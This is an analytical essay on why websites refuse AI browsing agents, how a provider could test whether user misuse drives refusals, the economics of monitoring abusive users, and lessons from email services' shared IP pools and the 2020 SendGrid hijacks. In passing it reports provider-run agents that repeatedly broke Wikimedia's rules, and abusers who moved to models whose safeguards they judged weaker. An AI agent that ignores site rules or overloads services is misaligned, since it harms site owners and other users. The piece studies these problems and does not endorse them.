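Impostors give a site reason to refuse a name even when the real provider's customers have done nothing wrong. In the October sweep, the visitor calling itself "Claude-User" was a research program, so the sites that refused it were right to doubt the name. Checking a name takes work, and some companies make it harder than others. As of August 2026, according to PPC Land, Meta published no file of its crawlers' addresses and told site owners to look up who owned each address instead. That is a burden for small publishers without tools for analyzing their logs. An owner who can't check has to either admit the impostors or refuse Meta's crawlers too.

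Other owners object to the load crawlers put on their servers, or to giving away their content. Longpre and colleagues documented rapid growth in restrictions on training crawlers in 2024, and the objection has since spread to agents. Yelp said in October 2026 that it admits only AI agents that pay for its data licensing program, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). In PARALLAX, 3.9% of refusals of AI names were requests for payment.

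Many owners don't seem to distinguish between crawlers and agents. Of the 1,522 sites that refused at least one AI name, 726 refused all eight that the researchers tried, 350 refused only training crawlers, and 16 refused only the fetchers that work for users. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists mistaking an agent for a scraper among the common causes of blocking.

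Banks and airlines worry mainly about their customers' passwords. In November 2026, United Airlines announced that it would block AI agents from buying flights and managing reservations (Smalley, 2026, *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*). The airline said sharing login details with an assistant could expose sensitive information and lead to unintended purchases or the loss of miles. It also noted that a human has to confirm at check-in that no bag contains explosives or other banned items.

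Bank of America has warned its customers about AI assistants but has not announced a block. *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in October that the bank had emailed customers asking them not to share usernames or passwords with AI assistants. The email said customers could be held responsible for what an agent then did, subject to consumer protection rules. The bank repeated the advice in November. Other banks have gone further, and four of the largest in the US now turn away agents that sign in with a customer's login, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

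These policies would probably exist even if no user had ever misused an agent. United is concerned that an honest customer's agent will make a mistake or leak a password.

Retailers may also want to keep control of how people shop. Amazon told Meta that its agent, Muse, was violating site policies, and similar disputes over shopping agents have reached the courts. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy made agreements that let Muse shop on their sites. Muse presumably has much the same users wherever it shops, so the retailers' own interests probably explain their different responses.

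Sometimes the provider's own agents are the problem. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents operated by OpenAI had repeatedly broken its rules and might have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). The foundation said AI companies should at least make their systems easy for site owners to identify and let the owners choose how to deal with them.

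Misuse by users is the hardest reason to document. In one public case from 2026, Wikipedia's editors banned an agent run by a man named Jacobs. Gizmodo reported that he called the ban an overreaction and objected to the editors' efforts to find out who was running the agent. But there is no sign in this case that anyone else lost access because of him.

None of the other companies mentions past fraud by a provider's customers in the explanations above, but that doesn't show that sites rarely refuse everyone because of a few users' fraud. A shop that blocks a provider after a run of disputed charges has little reason to announce it, and may not want fraudsters to know what it noticed. The provider's own logs are a better source of evidence.

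### Testing whether misuse is the cause

A provider can copy PARALLAX's design and also send visits from its own verified addresses, which the researchers couldn't do. It would choose a fixed set of sites and have harmless test accounts perform the same short task on each one every day, from each of its address pools. An ordinary browser on an unrelated connection would open the same pages at nearly the same time to show whether the sites were working.

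The log should record the site, its intermediary, the address the visit came from, the time, the declared name, whether the visit carried a signature, and the exact response. It should also record the type of page, since a refusal at checkout may have a different cause from one at the home page. The provider needs the site owner's permission to test sign-in and checkout pages, because even a harmless-looking test can reserve stock or create a customer record.

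Customers' visits belong in the log too, but they are a poor measure of access on their own. People stop sending agents to sites that refuse them, so the share of refused visits can fall while access is getting worse. A fixed panel of sites avoids this problem.

Suppose a provider has two address pools, A and B, in the same region and with similar customers. At first, 200 of the 1,000 sites in the panel refuse the test account on pool A, and 198 refuse the one on pool B. Fraudsters with accounts on pool A then place orders with stolen cards at 100 of the 1,000 sites. Two months later, 290 sites refuse the test account on pool A, and 230 refuse the one on pool B.

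Refusals of pool A have risen by 90. Pool B played no part in the fraud, yet its refusals have risen by 32, so something else must also be going on, perhaps a stricter default at an intermediary. Subtracting one rise from the other, which economists call a difference in differences, gives

(290 − 200) − (230 − 198) = 58

The fraud on pool A is therefore the likely reason that about 58 more sites now refuse it.

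The provider should also look at which sites changed. Suppose that 20 began to refuse both pools, 70 only A, and 12 only B. If the fraud had made no difference, a site that began to refuse just one pool would be equally likely to refuse either, and a split of 70 to 12 would almost never happen by chance. But this assumes that each site decided separately. If 60 of the 70 are behind one intermediary, that company may have made a single decision for all of them, in which case the provider has far less evidence that the fraud made a difference.

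Pool B is a good control only for sites that judge visitors by IP address, as many do with users of the Tor anonymity network or people who share a home IP address. If a site instead blocks the provider by name, or blocks every address on its published list, it turns away both pools, and the subtraction hides the effect of the fraud.

To find such cases, the provider can compare the sites where the fraud took place with the rest. Suppose 8 of the 100 affected sites began to refuse both pools, as did 12 of the other 900. At the rate of the unaffected sites, only one or two of the 100 would have done so, so the fraud probably caused the other six or seven refusals. But fraudsters prefer goods that are easy to resell, and the shops that sell them may have been tightening their defenses anyway. The comparison is fairer if the unaffected sites sell similar goods and use the same intermediaries.

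The other reasons for refusal should leave different patterns:

| Reason | What the log would probably show |
|---|---|
| Impersonation | Sites refuse unproved visits under the provider's name but admit verified ones |
| Crawler load or unpaid use | Sites also refuse the provider's training crawler, or ask for payment |
| Fear for passwords | Refusals begin at sign-in and affect all pools at once, often after a public announcement |
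| The provider's own agents | Refusals follow the provider's own experiments, at the sites those experiments visited |
| Misuse by users | Refusals follow the abuse, at the sites the abusers visited or from the addresses they used |

A provider that runs its experiments from the same addresses as its customers' agents can't tell the last two apart, so it should send its own traffic from different addresses or at least log it separately.

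If the provider looks for abuse only because refusals have jumped, it will nearly always find some, since a large provider has some abuse every week. It should date the episode from fraud reports or its own detection, without looking at the refusals. The period after the episode has to be long enough for chargebacks to reach the shops. A new version of the agent released in the same month can also confuse the comparison if it behaves differently on the page.

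Some apparent refusals come from the provider, not the site. OpenAI has a safety check called Aura that can stop ChatGPT from opening a page (Taylor, 2026, *OpenAI's Aura Safety Check Can Block Your Site From ChatGPT Browsing*). Anthropic's fetcher likewise declined 14% of the pages in the PARALLAX test. A log needs a separate code for visits the provider stopped, so that they aren't counted as refusals by the site.

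Access to sites also changes from day to day for ordinary reasons. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues checked 330 merchants' offer pages on October 7 and 8 and found that access had changed at 13 of them, most often because a robots.txt file was unreachable on one of the days. At that rate, access would change overnight at about 40 sites in a panel of 1,000 even without any abuse, so the provider should count only refusals that last several days and don't also affect the ordinary browser.

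The opposite mistake is to record a refusal as a success. Web servers send code 200 when a request succeeds, but some sites send it with a block page. For this reason, the merchant study's software at first counted a puzzle page and a waiting-room page as readable. PARALLAX found that about 5% of sites served ChatGPT-User an altered page. The log should therefore include a comparison of the text the agent received with the page the browser displayed.

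On the same set of home pages, 16.0% of sites refused ChatGPT-User from a home connection and 11.9% refused it from the Australian data center. Two pools in different places may therefore have different refusal rates from the start. The subtraction removes any gap that stays constant, but it doesn't remove the effect of sites or intermediaries in only one region changing their rules during the episode.

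The provider could also ask the owners of 20 sites that recently started refusing it what prompted the change, and send them the times and addresses of its test visits. An owner who blocked the provider after a run of disputed charges can say so and may supply the order numbers, which would let the provider find the accounts responsible. Other owners won't know the reason, because their intermediary made the decision.

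## Deciding how much to spend on catching abusive users

If a provider finds that websites sometimes refuse its requests because of its own users' misuse, it can look harder for the abusers. It will catch the easiest ones first, so each extra dollar it spends achieves less than the one before. A provider that cares only about its own profit will keep spending until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of its own losses.

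### The provider's calculation

Let m be the yearly spending on monitoring, p(m) the chance that sites widely refuse the provider's agents during the year, and L the provider's loss if they do. That loss includes canceled subscriptions and the time engineers spend persuading sites to let the agents back in. The provider's expected cost for the year is

m + p(m)L

and it is lowest when −p′(m)L = 1, which means that the last dollar of monitoring lowers the expected loss by exactly a dollar.

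As an invented example, suppose refusal would cost the provider $30m and has a 20% chance of happening if nobody monitors. Spending $2m a year on software that flags suspicious accounts and staff who review them would cut the chance to 10%. Spending another $2m on investigators who trace the links between accounts would cut it to 6%.

The software saves the provider 10% of $30m, or $3m, so it is worth its price. The investigators would save 4% of $30m, or $1.2m, but would cost $2m, so the provider does not use them.

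Sites also lose money in these episodes, since widespread refusal usually follows a lot of fraud. If each episode also costs sites $30m, the investigators prevent $2.4m of expected losses in total, more than their own cost.

| Monitoring | Chance of wide refusal | Expected cost to the provider | Expected cost to provider and sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $6.0m | $12.0m |
| Software ($2m) | 10% | $5.0m | $8.0m |
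| Software and investigators ($4m) | 6% | $5.8m | $7.6m |

The provider's own loss would have to reach $50m before the investigators paid for themselves. A provider that many sites already refuse may have only $15m of business left to lose, and then even the software isn't worth buying. This is another reason a bad reputation is hard to repair. The table leaves out most of what the provider's other users lose, and counting those losses would strengthen the case for the investigators.

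In practice nobody knows p. A 10% yearly chance of a wide refusal means one every ten years on average, and a 6% chance means one about every seventeen, so no company will wait long enough to learn which it has. It can watch smaller events that probably lead up to a wide refusal, such as disputed charges per 10,000 visits, or the number of sites in a test panel that start refusing it after a wave of fraud. Even so, monitoring is easy to cut, because the $2m appears in the budget and the refusal it prevented doesn't.

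### Spillovers between providers

The calculation assumes that sites blame a fraud on the provider whose customer committed it. Many sites may not distinguish between providers, since those in the October sweep often refused every AI name. Some of these owners, though, probably objected to AI for reasons other than fraud.

Suppose four providers of equal size share the market, and sites either admit all their agents or refuse them all. Refusal still costs each provider $30m, but one provider's software now lowers the chance of it by 2.5 percentage points instead of 10, because three-quarters of the abuse comes from the other providers' users. That provider would spend $2m to save itself $750,000, while its three rivals would each save $750,000 and spend nothing. If all four bought the software, each would spend $2m and save $3m, a net gain of $1m. But any one of them would gain $2.25m if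 it bought nothing and the other three still bought the software.

A site that checks addresses or signatures can keep a separate record for each provider, so a careful provider recovers more of what it spends on catching abusive users. This gives providers a reason to make their agents easy to verify, even though some sites use the information to block them.

Banned users also move to other models. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to train its own model on Claude Fable's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu gave up on Fable because the safeguards interfered. Its employees switched to a different Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Other abusers use several models from the start, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found with a Chinese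 influence operator. An abuser can also run an open-weight (freely downloadable) model, and then no provider can ban him.

If sites judge each provider separately, a provider gains as much when an abuser moves to a rival as when he gives up, but the sites gain only when he gives up. In the example, the investigators prevent $1.2m of expected losses to the provider and $1.2m to sites. If half of the fraud they stop moves to a rival, the sites' saving falls to $600,000 and the total to $1.8m, which is less than the $2m the investigators cost. They break even when a third of the fraud moves. A provider could therefore spend more on monitoring than is good for the public, if the money mostly pushes fraudsters to rivals. That seems less likely than spending too little, because moving takes the fraudster some time and a second provider may also catch him, but nobody has measured how much agent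 fraud moves between providers.

### Reasons to look less

Some abusive users are profitable for the provider. A person who sends agents to copy a competitor's catalog every night uses far more of the service than one who books two flights a year. If the software would expel users who bring in $1.2m of profit, its value to the provider falls from $3m to $1.8m, and the provider won't buy it. But the provider has good reason to expel users who pay with stolen cards, whatever they do on other people's sites, because it has to refund the real cardholders.

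Catching abusive users also reduces other users' privacy. To tell a fraudster from a shopper, a provider often has to look at what the user asked for and what the agent did, and the agent may have been reading the user's email or bank statements. Anthropic's September report shows how much a provider can see. Several Chinese AI companies had secretly passed their customers' requests on to Claude, and Anthropic found names, email addresses, company plans and working passwords for a Russian government database in those requests. Most of those customers didn't know that their data had reached Anthropic. Some businesses would rather buy from a provider that looks at less, so a provider should also count the business it would lose by looking at more.

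Providers can intrude less on users' privacy by starting with account data, such as how users pay, where they connect from and when they are active. This data reveals less than the content of their tasks, and it may work better for catching networks of linked accounts.

Monitoring users can also create a legal risk. Suppose the software flags a user in March, nobody reviews the flag, and in April the same user defrauds a shop. The shop's lawyer can use the flag as evidence that the provider knew. A provider that doesn't monitor its users has no such record, so where the law punishes a company only for harm it knew about, a provider's lawyers may advise it to monitor less or delete its logs sooner. A rule that made providers liable for harm they should have known about would give them a reason to monitor more.

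### What providers do

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators start from a lead, either from its own detection tools or from outside. They work out what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was. Then they ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the automatic checks, and share them with governments and other partners.

Links between accounts are often the strongest evidence of abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts through which three Chinese AI companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. One group of these accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Most of the requests looked harmless on their own, such as one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning.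 The purpose became clear only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Card fraud by agents is probably similar, since an order for headphones looks normal until it turns out to be one of forty from accounts that share a phone number.

Classifiers, programs trained to recognize a particular kind of request, sort requests at this volume. When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. When it is less certain, such as when it sees signs that somebody is reselling access or connecting from a country it doesn't serve, its systems can require proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. It also tightened verification for student, security research and startup accounts, which fraudsters had used most often.

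Criminals have learned to pass identity checks in bulk. One Russian-speaking group opened accounts at exchanges and marketplaces with bots that solved puzzles, read confirmation emails and got through the identity check. The group also built copies of the sites' verification pages, so that real people proved their identity while the criminals captured the approved session. Anthropic found these methods in use against other companies' sign-up checks, but an AI provider's checks are presumably vulnerable to them too.

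The other weakness is that the account may belong to an honest customer. Many business customers use a model through an API key, a secret code that their software sends with each request, and thieves collect keys that customers leave exposed in public code or phone apps. One activist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys. The provider's records attributed the requests to the keys' owners, who had presumably passed any checks they faced. Banning such a customer punishes the victim of the theft, and the thief moves to another key.

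Bans also have limits. One reselling network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced the ones that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts it had traced to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company quickly moved its traffic to other accounts. Anthropic therefore tries to attribute the activity to an organization and remove all its accounts together. In the example above, this is the investigators' job, and the provider had no reason to pay for it.

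Warnings from other companies help a provider catch abusive users who move between services. OpenAI began looking into a Cambodian scam network after a tip from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), and later sent its own signals to other companies and the authorities. Anthropic gives technical indicators to other AI companies and cloud hosts, and has used their observations to confirm who was behind a campaign. Each company's warnings mostly benefit the others, so the exchange works only if enough of them contribute.

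Both companies publish some counts. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). One group the company caught that autumn, an influence operation probably from Russia, was a repeat offender.

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, according to its *Platform Security* (2025), and 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

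That eightfold jump doesn't show that abuse rose eightfold. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that the company also bans people for connecting from an unsupported country or breaking other terms of service. One organization can account for thousands of bans, and the count leaves out abusers Anthropic missed. A site owner can't work out from these figures how many of Claude's visits to shops are fraudulent, and the case studies don't help much either, because Anthropic chose them for being unusual.

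The case studies fit the calculation. Much of their detail is about distillation, in which other companies copy Anthropic's own product, so Anthropic gets the whole benefit of stopping it. A user who copies a shop's catalog does not directly harm the provider. Neither company has published a comparable count of users it banned for abusing sites through a browsing agent.

### False alarms

When abusers are rare, most of the people whom the software flags will be innocent. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 users and the abuse share, measured by users, is 0.1%. The software catches 90% of abusers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It then finds 900 of the 1,000 abusers, and it also flags 4,995 of the 999,000 innocent users. The chance that a flagged person is an abuser is

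900 / (900 + 4,995) ≈ 15%

Catching more abusers hardly changes this figure, which would be 17% even if the software caught all 1,000. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% instead would raise it to 64%, so a provider that can improve only one of the two rates should usually work on false alarms.

Banning everyone the software flags would undo much of the good the software does. Suppose widespread refusal by websites would take away a tenth of the service's value to each user. Cutting the chance of that refusal by 10 percentage points would then give each user an average gain of 1% of the service's value. Across a million users, that equals the full value of the service to 10,000 people. Banning 4,995 innocent people would cancel about half of this gain, and doing so twice a year would cancel nearly all of it. The provider may not notice, because it loses only the banned users' subscriptions,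 while those users also lose their saved work and whatever they had built around the agent.

Staff can check the flagged accounts before anyone bans them. If reviewers recognize 90% of the abusers and mistake 5% of the innocent users for abusers, the provider bans 810 abusers and about 250 innocent people, so roughly three-quarters of the bans are correct. At 15 minutes per review, 5,895 accounts take about 1,470 hours, a month's work for nine people. If a similar number of accounts is flagged every month and reviewers cost $60 an hour, the reviews cost a little over $1m a year, more than half of the $2m in the earlier example. Reviewers may also be less accurate than this, since an innocent account that looked suspicious to the software may look suspicious to them for the same reason.

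Alternatively, the provider can ask flagged users to prove who they are. If a tenth of the innocent ones refuse or have no suitable document, the provider loses about 500 of them. If a third of the abusers get through with someone else's papers, it removes 600 abusers. This catches fewer abusers and loses more innocent users than the reviewers would, but it costs much less per account. Asking all million users would drive away about 100,000 honest ones at the same rate, so a provider might ask only the users it suspects.

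Checking only the accounts where abusers are common also helps. Suppose 50,000 of the accounts are less than a month old, and 800 of the 1,000 abusers are among them. If the provider runs the same software on those accounts alone, it catches 720 abusers and flags 246 innocent people, so about three in four flags are correct even before anyone reviews them. But it misses the 200 abusers with older accounts, and fraudsters who learn of the rule will let their accounts age first.

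Appeals give a rough idea of how often real bans are wrong. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 1 for every 9 appeals. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 1 in 31. Either the company made more mistakes as it banned faster, or its reviewers became more forgiving. The 42,000 reversals were about 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026, but the true error rate is probably higher, because only about 1 banned account in 29 appealed. Many of the rest knew they had broken the rules, but some innocent people surely gave up or opened another account.

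### Publishing who sends the abuse

Publicity might make a provider monitor enough if its own losses don't. The best evidence comes from spam. Criminals send most spam from computers they have infected. A company that owns an infected computer suffers little from that spam, so it has little reason to clean the machine up.

*How would information disclosure influence organizations’ outbound spam volume* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) describes a randomized experiment on 7,919 American organizations, which tested whether giving them information about their spam would change how much they sent. The researchers put the organizations in groups of three, matched by industry and size, and treated each member of a group differently (Brooks, *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*). One got no report. The second got a private email with its spam volume, some of the internet addresses responsible and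 its rank among its peers. The third got a similar report and was told that anyone could look up its figures on a public website.

Over the next six months, organizations that received private reports sent as much spam as those that had heard nothing. Publicity reduced spam only by the worst offenders. Among the quarter that had sent the most spam, the organizations on the public website cut their volume by about a third. He and colleagues also found effects on other firms in the same industry.

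The same comparison shows that a polite private warning may achieve little. The private reports gave each organization nearly all the information in the public ones, including where to find some of the infected machines, so a lack of information can't have been the main obstacle.

*Do Reputational Sanctions Deter Negligence in Information Security Management* (Tang and Whinston, 2020) reports a similar result from publishing the ten worst spam sources in each of four countries. Spam fell in those countries compared with similar ones, and fell further among listed organizations than among the others. Large organizations and those that provide network access to others responded most. Because the lists covered only four countries, a local change such as a new law could account for some of the difference between countries, but the gap between listed and unlisted organizations is consistent with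 the American experiment.

Some of the same researchers then tried publicity in Asia, in *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness* (Zhuang, Choi and colleagues). They randomly chose half of 1,262 firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. In July, September and November 2017 they emailed each chosen firm its record and rank, with a link to a public site. Spam from these firms fell by roughly 13% relative to the others, and by about 35% among the firms that had been sending spam beforehand. The July and September emails each had a clear effect, but the November one had almost none, and the researchers concluded that firms stop paying attention after a few months. A second spam blocklist, which records less spam, showed no significant change across all the firms.

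The researchers also counted phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords, on each firm's servers. Publicity had no effect on the number of these sites at internet and web hosting companies, but there was weak evidence that it reduced the number at other firms. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that a hosting company has little reason to remove a phishing site, because the criminal who runs it is a paying customer and the victims are other companies' customers.

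An AI provider is more like the hosting company than like a firm with an infected computer. The firm can clean up its computer with some labor and without losing business, but a provider that expels a scraper loses a subscription and may expel innocent people too. On this evidence, publicly ranking providers by abuse might reduce abuse by much less than the one-third cut in spam. The phishing result is based on few cases, though, since only 124 firms hosted a phishing site at any time in the study.

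Publicity should work better on AI providers than on firms that sent spam, for two reasons. The big providers are well known and compete for customers who read the news, whereas few people would have chosen a hospital by its spam volume. Providers also lose money directly when sites refuse them, and site owners could use a ranking to decide which ones to refuse. A firm that sent spam in 2014 risked mainly embarrassment, unless it ended up on a blocklist.

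Spam is much easier to count than abusive visits from an AI provider's users. Blocklist operators set up mailboxes that no real person uses, so whatever arrives there is unwanted, and the sender's address identifies the network. A shop learns of card fraud late and has no duty to tell anyone. An intermediary like Cloudflare is most likely to have enough records from enough sites to rank AI providers by abuse. It would also have to divide each provider's abusive visits by its total visits, because a ranking by volume alone would put the largest provider at the top however careful it was.

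A provider with a bad ranking would also be tempted to improve its figure without reducing the abuse. In July 2011, a public ranking showed spam from medical organizations dropping to nearly zero within weeks, while no other industry changed. Quarterman couldn't tell whether the organizations had cleaned up their computers or had persuaded the blocklists to stop counting them. An AI provider could lower its figure by letting its agents pass as ordinary browsers, so a ranking would need some test for undeclared agents.

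## Sorting users into groups with separate addresses, as email services do

Online shops often send receipts and password resets through an email service, a company such as Twilio SendGrid, Mailgun or Amazon SES (Simple Email Service) that sends mail for many businesses. The smaller customers of these services share pools of internet addresses. Companies that run people's inboxes, such as Google and Microsoft, judge each message partly by the record of the address it came from, so one customer's spam can get another customer's receipts refused. Email services have worked on this problem for much longer than AI providers have.

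### How one sender harms the others

A receiving email service counts complaints (clicks on "Report spam"), bounces (messages to mailboxes that don't exist), and messages to spam traps (decoy mailboxes that catch spammers). Even a few messages to spam traps can badly damage a sender's reputation, according to the *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs* from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Google's *Email sender guidelines* say that anyone using a shared address affects the reputation of everyone else on it.

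Suppose 200 customers share a pool of addresses. Each sends 10,000 messages a month, and recipients complain about 0.05% of them, so there are 1,000 complaints about 2 million messages. Then a spammer joins and sends 100,000 messages, 2% of which draw complaints. The pool now has 3,000 complaints about 2.1 million messages, or 0.14%. The spammer sends less than 5% of the mail but nearly triples the complaint rate.

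Mail from the other 200 customers may then go to spam folders or be refused. In *SES Shared IP Blocked by Microsoft*, a question on AWS's help forum, a small business reported that Microsoft had refused its message because the shared address was on Microsoft's blocklist. The business couldn't choose which of Amazon's addresses sent its mail.

Customers who share addresses can also slow each other's mail without doing anything wrong. Twilio SendGrid's *Email Deliverability* warns customers on shared pools to expect delays when others send a lot at once. These delays do little harm to a sale announcement but may make a login code useless.

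### Admitting new senders

A spammer is easiest to stop before he sends anything. Spamhaus, an organization whose blocklists many receivers use, advises email services to set prices that deter bad customers without driving away good ones. Spamhaus' *ESPs* (2024) also recommends checking what an applicant already does online, then watching the new account closely until its normal pattern is clear.

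A service can also keep unproven senders apart. Mailgun does this for customers on contract plans, who may send mail for many domains (the names after the @ sign) from their own dedicated IP addresses. A domain goes into the "new" pool if the customer added it in the last 90 days or it has sent fewer than 1,000 messages in the past 30 days.

New addresses also need a trial period, because receivers are suspicious of addresses they have never seen. Receivers used to let mail through from such addresses, but spammers took advantage. Services now "warm up" a new address by sending a little mail from it at first and more each day. This takes about two weeks with some receivers and up to six with others, according to AWS's *Warming up dedicated IP addresses (standard)*. Amazon's automatic schedule lasts 45 days, during which a first-time customer's remaining mail goes out from shared addresses.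 AWS suggests writing to the most active recipients first, because they complain least.

### Complaint limits

Google publishes its limits for mail to Gmail in Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. The email services set limits of their own:

| Limit | Complaint rate | Bounce rate | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's recommended maximum | 0.1% | none given | Delivery gets worse above this |
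| Gmail's upper limit | 0.3% | none given | Google won't help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed lower for 7 days |
| Amazon SES, review | 0.1% | 5% | The customer can keep sending but has to fix the problem |
| Amazon SES, pause | 0.5% | 10% | Amazon may stop the customer's mail |
| Mailgun, "poor" pool | 0.05% | 5% | Mailgun moves the domain to the poor pool |

A customer with a 0.4% complaint rate is over Gmail's upper limit, though Amazon may still be sending its mail. Amazon also calculates the rate only from mail to receivers that report complaints back, and AWS tells customers that for every person who complains, dozens of others may have been just as annoyed.

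These limits are hard to apply to small senders. A bakery that emails 2,000 people a month reaches 0.1% with two complaints. If its true rate is 0.05%, it will get two or more by chance in about one month out of four. Amazon therefore judges each customer on an amount of mail typical for that customer, rather than over a fixed period, so it can look back further for a small one.

### Moving senders between pools

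SendGrid automatically sorts the customers on its shared addresses, using measures such as how recently recipients opened or clicked on a customer's mail, the share who open it, the rate of spam complaints, and the number and causes of bounces. Coster (2023) wrote in *Maximize Deliverability Control with Shared IP Address Pool Improvements* that a customer who starts to do badly moves to another pool within a day. Blackbaud's *Manage shared IP addresses* describes a similar system, in which customers with higher grades send from addresses with better reputations.

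Sorting by past conduct works poorly when a criminal takes over a good customer's account. Suppose a business has sent 30,000 messages in the past 30 days and received 3 complaints. A thief then uses its account to send phishing mail, and 0.3% of the recipients complain. Mailgun checks the complaint rate every hour, but it uses a 30-day average. If that average gives every message equal weight, the thief can send about 4,800 messages before the account's complaint rate reaches the 0.05% limit. An account with no history would exceed the limit at its first complaint, after about 330 messages.

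The opening rate is a doubtful measure. Google says that low opening rates don't necessarily indicate a delivery problem, and that it can't verify the rates other companies report. Sorting customers by opening rate may also trap some of them in a bad pool. If a customer's mail goes to spam folders because of the pool's reputation, fewer people will open it, and the customer's score will stay low.

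Twilio SendGrid automatically sorts customers into pools of shared addresses, and customers can't ask for a better pool. The company says that moving them around would look like snowshoe spamming, in which a spammer spreads mail over many addresses so that none of them gets a bad record. Even with the sorting, it says, blocklists sometimes relist a shared address as quickly as its staff can get it removed. It recommends a dedicated address, which only one customer uses, for any mail that has to arrive.

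### The price of a dedicated address

Amazon charges 10 cents per 1,000 emails at its pay-as-you-go rate and $24.95 a month for a standard dedicated address, according to AWS's *Amazon SES pricing*. With a dedicated address, a business that sends 20,000 emails a month would pay $26.95 instead of $2, and one that sends a million would pay $124.95 instead of $100. Twilio's *Shared and Dedicated IPs* lists each extra address at $30 a month.

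The bigger obstacle for small senders is that they don't send enough mail. Most receivers only keep a reputation for an address that sends them a significant volume, according to AWS's *Dedicated IP addresses for Amazon SES*. A bakery that sends mail once a month from its own address would be unknown to most receivers each time, but in a shared pool it benefits from the reputation built by thousands of other messages. It also avoids the warm-up and can send irregularly.

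Experts disagree widely about how much mail a sender needs to justify a dedicated address. In MarTech's *Here’s why marketer’s need to understand dedicated and shared IPs*, a vice president at Twilio SendGrid, which sells dedicated addresses, puts the figure at 50,000 emails a month. Simpson's *Dedicated IPs*, written for MailChannels, which runs shared pools, cites a figure of 500,000 from another email service, SparkPost, and calls the dedicated address the industry's most oversold feature. Word to the Wise's *Shared environments* sets a minimum of 50,000 emails three times a week, or about 650,000 a month, but says more than a million a day is preferable.

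AWS gives two figures for how much email a customer should send from a dedicated address. It recommends several hundred emails to each receiver on one day a month in its comparison of shared and dedicated addresses, but about 1,000 every day on its page about warming up.

A dedicated address may not fully separate a sender from others at nearby addresses, because some blocklists cover a whole range of addresses when one of them sends enough spam.

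### When the good senders leave

Selling dedicated addresses can make the shared pool worse. If five large customers send equal amounts of mail from one pool, and their recipients make 2, 4, 6, 10 and 18 complaints per 10,000 messages, the pool averages 8. Suppose each customer will pay for a dedicated address once the pool's complaint rate is more than 4 above its own.

The sender with the fewest complaints leaves immediately, which raises the average to 9.5. The sender with 4 complaints then leaves too, and the average rises to 11.3. That drives out the sender with 6, and the two who remain have an average of 14. The pool's average started below Gmail's recommended maximum of 10 per 10,000 and ended well above it, though nobody's mail had changed.

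If the service had suspended the worst sender at the start, the average would have fallen to 5.5, and none of the others would have had reason to leave. Small senders also help keep a real pool from breaking up, because they can't easily leave, however well they behave.

### Suspending senders

Amazon usually puts a customer under review before pausing the customer's mail, but it can skip the review if the problem is very serious or keeps recurring. To end a review or pause, the customer has to explain what caused the problem, what it has changed and why the problem won't return. Amazon says it may pause an account to protect the reputation of the shared addresses.

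Suspending an account can cut off senders who did nothing wrong when the customer is itself a platform. A company that sends appointment reminders for thousands of hairdressers might lose its whole account because one of them sent spam. In August 2025, Amazon's email service, SES, began letting such companies set up separate "tenants" within an account, each with its own complaint and bounce rates (AWS, *Amazon SES introduces tenant isolation with automated reputation policies*, 2025). SES can pause one tenant while the others keep sending, according to AWS's *Tenant management in Amazon SES*. The basic price is half a cent a month per tenant, plus half a cent per 1,000 emails.

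### Hacked SendGrid accounts in 2020

In the summer of 2020, criminals were sending large amounts of phishing mail through SendGrid accounts that belonged to real businesses. They got in by trying passwords that the owners had also used on other sites. SendGrid offered but didn't require two-factor login, which needs a second proof of identity besides the password.

Krebs on Security (2020), a news site run by the reporter Brian Krebs, found a seller offering more than 400 of these accounts. An account that could send 40,000 emails a month cost $15, and one that could send 10 million cost $400, or 4 cents per 1,000. Buyers were paying for the trust that SendGrid's honest customers had earned. The seller advertised that SendGrid's servers "maintain a very good reputation," so messages were more likely to reach the inbox.

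Spamhaus began listing SendGrid's shared addresses on August 17. Florijn (2020), in *sendgrid email delivery drop due to spamhaus listing*, reported that his company's delivery rate had dropped from the usual 99% to about 50%. Another customer in the same discussion counted 70 SendGrid addresses on Spamhaus's list in mid-October, and a third was still having trouble in November. These are individual complaints, and SendGrid has never said how many customers lost mail.

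Some receivers blocked all email from SendGrid. One of Krebs's readers had done so two years earlier but had to stop because so many companies used the service. Another reader's filter rejected the login confirmation emails that a supplier had started sending through SendGrid, so the reader's colleagues were locked out of the supplier's website.

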